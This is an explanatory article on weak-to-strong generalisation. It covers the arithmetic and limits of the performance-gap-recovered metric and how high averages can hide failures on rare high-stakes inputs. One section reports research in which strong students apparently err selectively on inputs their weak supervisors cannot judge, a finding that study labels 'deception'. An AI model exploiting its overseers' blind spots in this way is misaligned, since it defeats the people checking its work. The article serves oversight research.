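# Average scores and worst-case failures in weak-to-strong evaluation

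## What does performance gap recovered measure?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than its teacher. AI safety researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face, in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They usually grade the experiments by performance gap recovered (PGR), a ratio of average accuracies. A high PGR means that a training method has drawn out much of the capable model's ability. Its implications for safety are less clear, because a model can do well on average and still fail on inputs that are rare, high-stakes, or beyond its supervisor's ability to judge.

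The problem arises from how developers train today's assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This works only if people can tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

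Directly testing how well people can supervise models far more capable than themselves would require such models and an answer key good enough to grade them, and nobody has such a key. In a 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the more capable system. They chose ordinary tasks with known answers, so they could check afterwards which model was right.

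A student might outperform its weak supervisor because of pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A large model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether a given piece of code works as intended, so even flawed labels might be enough to direct it to the task. This isn't guaranteed, because training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student should match them perfectly and gain nothing. The students in the OpenAI experiments did copy some mistakes, and in many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right.

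### Three training runs and one ratio

Each experiment trains three models on the same task. To make the weak supervisor, the experimenter fine-tunes (trains further) a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model then answers a fresh set of questions, and its answers, mistakes and all, become the weak labels. The strong student is a large pretrained model that learns the task from the weak labels alone. The strong ceiling starts from the same large pretrained model but learns from the correct labels, which makes it the upper reference point. The experimenter scores all three on held-out test questions and computes:

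PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

The numerator is what the student gained over its supervisor, and the denominator is what it would have gained from correct labels.

For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to supervise the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor got 64.7% of the test questions right, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, for a PGR of 46%.

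Out of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 353 wrong, the student 221 and the ceiling 66. Training on correct labels would therefore reduce the number of errors by 287, and training on weak labels reduced it by 132. These are net figures, so a student that fixed 200 of its supervisor's errors and introduced 68 new ones would receive the same score.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on three kinds of task, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

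The largest group consisted of 22 natural language processing (NLP) datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The team turned each dataset into a yes-or-no problem. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect. Where one answer accounted for more than 55% of a dataset, the team dropped examples at random until the two answers were equally common, so guessing scores 50% and neither answer is rare.

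In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a human labeller had preferred, using OpenAI's own training data. The team measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not train an assistant against them.

With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On the NLP tasks, PGR stayed above 20% even for very weak supervisors and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students had lower PGR on chess but higher PGR on NLP. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment work, where PGR was about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%.

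The best-known number in the paper comes from adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective. This term rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. In effect, the student trains towards a weighted average of the supervisor's label and its own current answer rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, their own answer gets up to three quarters of the weight.

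For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the NLP datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. That figure is a median of 22 averages. The method was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. It also adjusts the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", an assumption that suits balanced data but would suit a search for rare dangerous outputs much less well. Burns and colleagues report that this balancing mattered little in most settings but a good deal in a few.

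The models behind these results are now several generations old, and later work with open models has found a weaker and less regular effect. When Lang and colleagues applied the confidence loss to the GPT-2 and Qwen-14B pair, PGR rose from 46% to 61% on SciQ and from 21% to 27% on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 4% to −11%. With a better supervisor, the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

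Burns and colleagues named two ways their set-up differs from the situation it is meant to imitate. The first is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human text, so a model trained on human labels might simply reproduce human judgement, including its errors. The strong students in these experiments had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, so they were less able to copy their supervisors. The second difference is pretraining leakage. Questions much like those in SciQ probably appear in GPT-4's pretraining text, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text and could be harder to elicit.

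Both differences would make today's PGR values too optimistic. The team partly addressed the leakage worry by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without labels. PGR was still roughly 40% to 60%. They had no comparable check for the imitation worry and called for more work on it.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" does not present PGR as proof that a model is aligned. According to the paper, given what misaligned superhuman models could do, developers will need to establish "extremely high reliability" in alignment beforehand, and strong benchmark performance alone will not be enough to establish it.

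### Reading the ratio

A PGR of 0 means that the student is as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means that it matches the ceiling. Neither value shows how accurate the student, the supervisor or the ceiling is. Lang and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on SciQ with each of their two supervisors. Under GPT-2, the student made errors on 22.1% of questions and had a PGR of 46%. Under the better supervisor, it made errors on only 11.9% but had a PGR of 45%. PGR measures the student's improvement over its supervisor's accuracy, and a better supervisor raises that starting point.

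A negative PGR means that the student ended up worse than its supervisor, but it is hard to tell how much worse from the PGR alone. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports two PGRs of about −2.4 in the same table. The student scored 18.5 points below its supervisor on a test of ethical judgement and 2.4 points below it on school mathematics. The two PGRs are similar because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 7.5 points on the first task and one point on the second.

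PGR can also exceed 100%. "Ceiling" is a loose name for the score of a student fine-tuned on correct labels, and a student trained with a better recipe can beat it. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics with labels from a 7-billion-parameter one. They kept only the answers that the small model gave consistently, then had the half-trained student relabel the discarded questions with its own answers. After one more round of relabelling, their best student solved 22.4% of the problems on their main test, compared with 19.6% for the ceiling and 11.4% for the supervisor. Its PGR was therefore 134%, even though it got 78% of the problems wrong.

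If the supervisor scores the same as the ceiling, the denominator is zero and PGR is undefined. If the supervisor scores higher, the denominator is negative, so a student that does worse than its supervisor gets a positive PGR. In one of the pairings that Guo and Yang tried, the supervisor scored 89.4% on the ethics test, the ceiling 86.5% and the student 66.9%. The formula gives about +7.8, which looks like an excellent result, although the student scored more than 22 points below its supervisor. Guo and Yang rightly marked such results as invalid.

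The more common problem is a gap that is positive but small, because dividing by it magnifies any variation in the three accuracies. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* gives a mild example.

In that 2024 paper, a spread of 0.009 in a student's accuracy became a spread of 0.042 in its PGR, nearly five times as wide, even though the performance gap was fairly large, at about 21 points.

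Shi and colleagues' main mathematics test, MATH500, has 500 problems. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was 8.2 points, or 41 problems, so a single problem moves PGR by 2.4 points. To check their result, they repeated the evaluation on MATH5000, a set ten times as large. The table shows results for two of their students, which differ in how strictly the team filtered the labels and in whether the student relabelled the discarded questions.

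| Model | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 PGR | MATH5000 accuracy | MATH5000 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4% | – | 9.34% | – |
| Strong ceiling | 19.6% | – | 20.12% | – |
| Student with filtered labels only | 19.6% | 100.00% | 17.58% | 76.44% |
| Student with filtered labels and relabelled questions | 19.4% | 97.56% | 19.48% | 94.06% |

The student with only filtered labels gets a perfect score on the small test and leads by one problem, but on the large test it trails by almost 18 points of PGR. Another student apparently beats the ceiling on the small test, with a PGR of 119.51%, but falls just short of it on the large test, at 98.52%.

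Shi and colleagues attribute the lower values to the supervisor's lower accuracy on the larger set, and conclude that MATH500 is reliable enough. But the supervisor's score can't explain the result for the student that fell to 76%. If the supervisor had kept its 11.4% on MATH5000 and the other scores were unchanged, that student's PGR would be even lower, at 71%. The fall came mainly from the student's own accuracy, which was two points lower on MATH5000. A difference of that size is ordinary sampling noise. For a model that solves a fifth of the problems, the standard error on 500 problems is about 1.8 points of accuracy, or about 22 points of PGR when the gap is 8.2 points. On 5,000 problems it is nearer 5 points of PGR. The broad finding that filtering and relabelling help holds on both tests, but a ranking of methods only a few points of PGR apart does not.

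Experiments with several supervisors can average their results in two ways. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* computes a PGR for each weak model and averages the PGRs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) averages the accuracies first and computes PGR from those averages. Suppose two supervisors score 60% and 88%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 85%. The separate PGRs are 83% and −150%, which average to −33%, while averaging the accuracies first gives 69%. The results differ so much because the better supervisor is only two points below the ceiling, so the student's three-point shortfall against it becomes a PGR of −150%.

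### The outperforming ratio and current practice

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a second metric alongside PGR, the outperforming ratio. The developer needs at least a few correct labels to train the weak supervisor, and could instead use them to fine-tune the strong model directly. The ratio divides the expected error of that directly trained model by the expected error of the strong student. Weak supervision is worthwhile when the ratio is above 1. If it is below 1, direct fine-tuning would have produced a more accurate model with less computation.

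PGR cannot show whether the student beats a model trained directly on the small labelled set. In a simulated regression task where the two models relied on largely the same features, the student beat its supervisor, so its PGR was positive, but it did not beat the directly trained model. The outperforming ratio also does not require the strong ceiling, which is useful when correct labels are scarce. However, it is still an average, because its error is the mean squared distance between prediction and truth over the test data.

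PGR remains the usual measure among researchers who keep the original three runs. Shi and colleagues called it a "commonly adopted criterion" in 2025, and Lang and colleagues report it alongside accuracy in their main results. Practice in 2026 is more mixed, though *Trust Functions* and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (both 2026) still frame the problem as a gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones.

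*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports plain benchmark scores for its tests outside the training domain. A student trained only on mathematics improved from 38.9 to 56.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and finished 2.1 points higher than with a rival training method. On the instruction-following test IFBench, it improved from 26.3 to 27.0, while the rival method slightly lowered the student's score. These scores avoid the problem of small denominators, but each is still a mean over a whole benchmark.

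## How can a high score hide concentrated failures?

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. The weak supervisor gets 70% of them right, the strong student 90% and the strong ceiling 95%. The student has gained 20 of a possible 25 points, so its PGR is 0.80, about as high as the best-known result from the OpenAI experiments.

Now suppose that 100 of the questions are high-stakes, such as whether a program is safe to run on a hospital's servers, and the other 9,900 are routine. The student gets 1,000 questions wrong, and its PGR is the same whichever 1,000 they are. Student A spreads its errors evenly, getting 10 high-stakes questions and 990 routine ones wrong. Student B gets all 100 high-stakes questions and 900 routine ones wrong.

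The table counts each error on the high-stakes slice as 1,000 units of damage and every other error as 1 unit. It also assumes that the supervisor gets 50% of the high-stakes questions right and the ceiling gets 95%.

| | Weak supervisor | Student A | Student B | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| High-stakes errors | 50 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| Total cost | 52,950 | 10,990 | 100,900 | 5,495 |
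| Overall PGR | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| PGR on the high-stakes slice | – | 0.89 | −1.11 | – |

Student B makes a third as many errors as its supervisor but does nearly twice as much damage if a high-stakes error is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but Student B does more damage than its supervisor at any figure above 41.

The slice PGR shows the problem here, but it doesn't measure damage either. If the supervisor had also been wrong on all 100 high-stakes questions, Student B's slice PGR would be 0 instead of −1.11, but its errors would still cost 100,900.

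High overall accuracy limits how badly a student can do on a slice, but PGR alone does not. The error rate on a slice can't exceed the overall error rate divided by the slice's share of the inputs. If a student is wrong on 10% of all inputs and a slice makes up 40% of all inputs, the student must get at least 75% of the slice right, even if all its errors fall there. If the slice's share is smaller than the overall error rate, the student could get the whole slice wrong. To guarantee 90% accuracy on a slice that makes up 1% of the inputs, a developer would need an overall accuracy of 99.9%.

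### How much a rare slice counts

A little algebra shows how slices combine into the overall score. Divide the test into slices that don't overlap and together cover every input. For each slice, let p be its share of the inputs, and let w, a and c be the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling on it. Overall accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, weighted by p, so:

PGR = Σ p(a − w) / Σ p(c − w)

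The sums run over all the slices. A slice's own PGR is (a − w) / (c − w). As long as its gap, c − w, isn't zero, the student's gain on the slice equals the gap times the slice PGR. Substituting this into the numerator gives:

PGR = Σ (p × gap × slice PGR) / Σ (p × gap)

Overall PGR is therefore an average of the slice PGRs, weighted by how common each slice is and how large its gap is. In the worked example, the high-stakes slice has a weight of 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 out of a total of 0.25, or 1.8%. Student B's PGR on the other 9,900 questions is 0.835, compared with 0.798 for Student A, and this small advantage is enough to offset Student B's complete failure on the high-stakes slice.

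A slice's own gap affects its weight, but it cancels out when the weight is multiplied by the slice's PGR. A change in the student's accuracy on a slice therefore changes overall PGR by that amount times the slice's share of the inputs, divided by the overall gap, regardless of how serious the errors are. With an overall gap of 25 points, a student whose accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on 1% of the inputs loses only 0.04 of PGR. If the slice is one input in 10,000, the loss is 0.0004, far less than the standard error of about 0.012 that sampling noise in the student's accuracy gives PGR on a 10,000-question test.

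If the supervisor beats the ceiling on a slice, the gap there is negative, and so is the slice's weight. Overall PGR may then lie outside the range of the slice PGRs. That slice's PGR is also misleading, as section 1 explained for whole tests.

Slices where the supervisor and the ceiling are equally accurate need separate treatment because their gap is zero, which leaves their PGR undefined. Such a slice adds nothing to the denominator of the overall PGR. It adds p(a − w) to the numerator, which is also zero if the student matches the other two. Suppose all three models get only 10% of a slice right. Deleting those inputs from the test would leave the overall PGR unchanged. The only way to report such a failure is to give the raw accuracies on the slice.

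The identity holds for any division of the test and within each slice, so a good slice PGR can hide a failure on a smaller part of the slice or on a group that cuts across slices. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) gives an example from medical imaging. In a simulation, the researchers added two artificial features to real images and treated only one as known. When they divided the images by the known feature, they found a difference in performance but missed a much larger one caused by the second feature. A method that searched for subgroups without using either label found the larger difference.

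### Corrected mistakes and new mistakes

PGR also depends only on the net change in errors, as the SciQ example in section 1 showed. Each test question falls into one of four groups: both models are right, both are wrong, only the student is right, or only the supervisor is right. The student's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the student is. The supervisor's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the supervisor is. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part and leaves:

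student accuracy − weak accuracy = mistakes corrected − new mistakes made

In the worked example, the student scores 20 points higher than its supervisor. It could do this by correcting 20 points' worth of the supervisor's mistakes and making no new ones, or by correcting 24 points' worth and making 4 points' worth of new ones. At the extreme, it could correct all 3,000 of the supervisor's mistakes and make 1,000 new ones. Its PGR is 0.80 in all three cases.

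An updated model can also score higher on average than the version it replaces while making many new errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these errors negative flips, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that went from right to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) measured negative flips in language models after updates such as the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They occurred across various models and tasks, with rates above 60% in the worst cases, and were more common when the average improvement was small. Summarisation had many of them, partly because its continuous score is affected by even slight changes. These were ordinary updates, so the rates may not carry over to students trained on weak labels.

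Whether the student with no new mistakes is safer depends on how people check the student's work. Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no, and a reviewer with a reliable but expensive test investigates whenever the student and the supervisor disagree. For the student with 2,400 corrections and 400 new mistakes, the reviewer investigates 2,800 answers and catches the 400 new mistakes, but misses the 600 that the student shares with its supervisor. For the student with 2,000 corrections and no new mistakes, the reviewer investigates 2,000 answers and catches none of its 1,000 errors, because the supervisor makes all of them too.

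On yes-or-no tasks, experimenters can easily calculate how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrects and how many new ones it makes. The student and supervisor disagree on exactly these questions, so the disagreement rate is the corrected share plus the new-mistake share, and the accuracy gain is the corrected share minus the new-mistake share. The new-mistake share is therefore half the difference between the disagreement rate and the gain. With 28% disagreement and a gain of 20 points, the student makes new mistakes on 4% of the test. Burns and colleagues measured agreement between student and supervisor, and plotted it separately for questions the supervisor got right and wrong.

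### The median over tasks

Researchers also often condense results from many datasets into one number. The PGR of nearly 80% for the confidence loss is a median over 22 datasets. The median is the midpoint between the 11th and 12th values, so the ten lowest could fall to any level without changing it.

The median PGR can also rise when the PGR on some tasks falls. Suppose three tasks have PGRs of 10%, 25% and 90%, and a new training method changes them to 80%, 85% and 10%. The median rises from 25% to 80% even though the third task's PGR has collapsed.

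The actual results were better than that. Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss greatly improved the student's performance on most datasets, and that the student almost matched the ceiling on many of them. The exceptions included cases where the supervisor and student were close in size, and datasets where performance eventually fell as models got larger, even when they were trained on correct labels.

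A median makes sense here because a single dataset with a small gap could dominate a mean. The team also published accuracy curves for all 22 datasets, so readers can see that some went badly. However, it replaced the datasets' names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell from the curves which datasets the method harmed. For safety, that matters more than how many it harmed, because four of the datasets test ethical judgement while another tests the sentiment of tweets.

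### Errors shared with the ceiling

A student that makes the same errors as the strong ceiling can have a perfect PGR. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling's performance as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows", but in the worked example the ceiling still gets 500 questions wrong, and those could include the entire high-stakes slice. The ceiling would then score 0% on the slice, like Student B, while the supervisor scores 50%. Student B's slice PGR would be (0 − 50) / (0 − 50) = 1, even though it gets every question in the slice wrong.

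The student and the ceiling start as the same pretrained model, so they probably share many errors. Even unrelated language models do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after the team accounted for which company had built them.

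*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because accurate models often agree by chance. If two models are each right on a random 90% of questions, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them.

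The same team tested 12 pairs of weak and strong models and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The team argues that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student that fully used both its own knowledge and its supervisor's could exceed it. This requires the supervisor to be right on some inputs that the ceiling model gets wrong. A PGR of 1 would not show whether the student had learned from its supervisor on those inputs.

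### Errors in the answer key

Errors that the student and the ceiling model both make still lower the student's raw accuracy. But if the answer key contains the same error as the student, the test counts the student's answer as correct.

Suppose the questions in the worked example are yes-or-no, the key is wrong on all 100 high-stakes ones, and the ceiling, having learned from labels with the same mistake, matches the key on 95% of them. The supervisor was right on half of the slice, so its score doesn't change. Student B, which is wrong on all 100, now matches the key on every one, and its measured accuracy rises to 91% and its PGR to 0.84. Student A, which is right on 90, matches the key on only 10, and its PGR falls to 0.77. On the slice, the PGRs change sign, to 1.11 for Student B and −0.89 for Student A, so the more dangerous student now looks better both overall and on the high-stakes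 questions.

This matters most for tasks where the "correct" answers are human judgements, as in the reward modelling experiments. If labellers systematically preferred responses with a hidden flaw, the student would get credit for preferring them too. Using a model in place of people avoids this problem only where experimenters can establish the right answer independently.

Answer keys written by other models have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used individual models to judge other models' answers and compared the resulting scores with the true accuracies. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own provider.

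Combining several models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

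### From possible failures to actual ones

The arithmetic shows that a student can have a high PGR and concentrated failures, but not that weak-to-strong students do. If Student B's 1,000 errors were randomly distributed, about 10 would be in the high-stakes slice, give or take three. For Student B to get all 100 questions wrong, something must link its errors to the slice.

Ordinary training can concentrate a model's errors on particular kinds of cases. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of classifying lung cancers. Some aggressive types are rarer than others, so a learning algorithm may achieve the highest overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on those types. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences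 of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. These subsets tended to be rare, hard to distinguish or poorly labelled, or to involve misleading cues.

Weak supervision may also concentrate failures, because the supervisor's mistakes follow patterns that the student might learn. Burns and colleagues compare weak-to-strong learning to removing bias from training data when nobody knows what the bias is. An experimenter in that position may not know which slices of the data to check, and few published scores help much. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard industry leaderboards rarely break their results down by subgroup.

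The OpenAI experiments include one small case in which a higher average hid a lack of improvement on some examples, although the training labels were correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Average accuracy was higher than for the same models without fine-tuning, but on the hardest puzzles the fine-tuned models did no better or slightly worse.

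## Which of the supervisor's mistakes does the strong model inherit?

In experiments so far, strong models correct many of their supervisors' mistakes but tend to keep the ones that are easy to predict. A strong model that learns the pattern in its supervisor's mistakes will fail on the same inputs, however well it does elsewhere.

### How often student and supervisor agree

Burns and colleagues reported how often their students agreed with the supervisor, separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong, which shows how much the students copied. On a yes-or-no task, the agreement rate on the questions the supervisor got wrong is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats.

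Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, and a student agrees with it on 95% of those and on 60% of the others. The student is right on 66.5% + 12% = 78.5% of questions, and the two models agree on 66.5% + 18% = 84.5%. Agreement is 14.5 points higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Those extra points must be shared mistakes, because the two models can agree on a correct answer on at most 70% of questions.

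With plain fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors often exceeded their accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, agreement even fell below the student's accuracy.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although larger models should fit any set of labels more easily. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. The finding is the best evidence that students resist weak errors, but it may be partly because larger models get fewer questions wrong whoever labels their training data. On a yes-or-no task, a student repeats a mistake whenever it and the supervisor both get a question wrong. An experimenter could isolate imitation by comparing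 the student with the strong ceiling on the questions the supervisor got wrong. If the ceiling missed 20% of them and the student missed 60%, the weak labels would account for about 40 percentage points of the student's error rate.

Like PGR, agreement is an average, so it can't show whether the repeated mistakes all fall on one topic.

### Learning the task first and the errors later

The students in the OpenAI experiments overfitted to their supervisor's errors before they had trained on any example twice. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, happens when a model memorises examples after many repetitions. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. When the two were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

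To measure how much performance the student lost by training for too long, the team used the correct labels to choose when to stop. This added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling. On the NLP tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels. A developer with only weak labels could therefore gain about 5 of those 15 points this second way. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the best of several noisy test scores is probably high partly by chance.

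The confidence loss also reduced this problem. For students much larger than their supervisors, the benefit of using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training fell from about 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) to about 5.

A student may also represent the right answer internally without giving it. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained model and 78% on the same model after fine-tuning on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. The probe on the weakly trained student was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so weak training had made the correct answers easier to extract even where the student didn't use them. But training the probe requires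 correct labels, which a developer won't have for inputs that nobody can judge.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues next varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. They began with a simplified version of SciQ, in which a medium-sized GPT-4-family model turned each question into a long list of numerical features. The strong student was a linear classifier that used all the features, while the supervisors used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000. The student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the remaining features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

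The students improved little on these supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. The team then made new labels by randomly flipping correct ones until the error rate matched each supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves, because random errors follow no pattern and largely cancel out over thousands of examples.

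A third version combined the two kinds of error. The team flipped some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels at random and trained students on the result. The students were about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. They inherited its systematic errors but not the random ones.

A student that corrects its supervisor's random errors but copies its systematic ones could have a high PGR and still fail completely on one topic. Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of inputs wrong, 25% through random slips and 5% because they fall on a topic it always gets wrong. A student that removes the slips but still gets every question on that topic wrong is 95% accurate. If the ceiling scores 98%, the student's PGR is 25/28, or 89%.

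The team also ran a version with full fine-tuning on three of the NLP datasets. They started from correct labels and flipped enough to match a real weak model's error rate, choosing different examples to flip each time: random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, those on which the ceiling was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between these sets of labels even though their accuracy was identical.

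Flipping the labels on the longest prompts is the closest of these to a blind spot, because the supervisor mislabels every input with one simple property. Students learned those errors much faster than a real weak model's errors. When labels were flipped at random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues point out that random noise is an easy case and may have little in common with the mistakes people make.

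The most extreme test added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could then imitate its supervisor by copying the verdict from the prompt. Average PGR across nine NLP tasks was 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 (reported uncertainty 0.108) with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks. Real supervisors don't write their verdicts into the prompt, but the result shows how much the earlier PGRs depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

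### When a second goal conflicts with the first

Developers usually train a model towards several goals at once, and these can conflict. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied which answers a student starts to get wrong when its goals conflict. The main goal was harmlessness. Given two responses to a prompt, the student had to prefer the harmless one.

They first sorted the test inputs by whether each model, after training on correct labels, gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They worried about the inputs where the strong model meets this threshold and the weak one doesn't. The weak supervisor can't catch errors on these inputs, and the strong model should also gain most from its greater ability there.

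Each student trained on weak harmlessness labels twice, once with no other goal and once with a conflicting one. In one version of the conflict, the training objective rewarded the student for harmful predictions. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful responses. The team collected the inputs that the student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these inputs that fell in the worrying region.

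The first experiment used four sizes of GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter versions of OPT, an open model family from Meta. It used 4,000 examples each for training on correct labels, for the weak labels and for testing. All the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. The team found the same pattern when they trained language models, including Mistral-7B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, directly on preferences. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

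A score of 0.2 means little by itself, because random errors would give the same score if a fifth of the answers the first student got right were in the worrying region. The region also grows as the strong model improves, which automatically raises the score. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the region, so the region's growth seems to explain only part of the trend.

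"Deception" is a strong word for this. The team suggests that students can roughly identify what their supervisors don't know and sacrifice accuracy more readily there. A more ordinary explanation is that the weak labels there are often wrong or uncertain, so the student gets these inputs right by only a narrow margin, and a small push in another direction changes its answer.

One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. A user asks about ways to steal electricity, and the student must prefer the harmless reply. The strong model trained on correct labels gave that reply a probability of 0.99, and the supervisor gave it 0.43. The student gave it 0.53 when there was no conflict and 0.30 when there was one.

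However, the scores did not improve when the team kept only the weak labels that were both correct and confident, so wrong labels can't be the whole cause. But this filtering also removed training examples from the region where the supervisor was wrong or unsure, so the student may have remained unsure there. Either way, many of the new errors were on inputs that the supervisor could not judge.

Bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a middle-sized model that then trains the strong one, lowered the scores but didn't eliminate the problem. A comparison between students and ceilings with no conflicting goal gave a similar but weaker pattern. Yang and colleagues call this result ambiguous, because a stronger student's region may simply contain a larger share of the wrong labels.

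Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) refer to a replication when they cite this work in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, but their graph shows scores on school mathematics problems, not where the errors occur.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

Theoretical work has tried to explain when a student should beat its supervisor. The best-known result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns regression, where models predict a number, and measures error as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student and its supervisor. Under the theorem's assumptions:

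student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

The proof treats each model as a point and the set of functions the student could learn as a region. Training picks the point in that region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in it is also in it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, and rearranging gives the inequality.

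Convexity holds if the developer trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed model. A second theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also weakens the convexity assumption by considering blends of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

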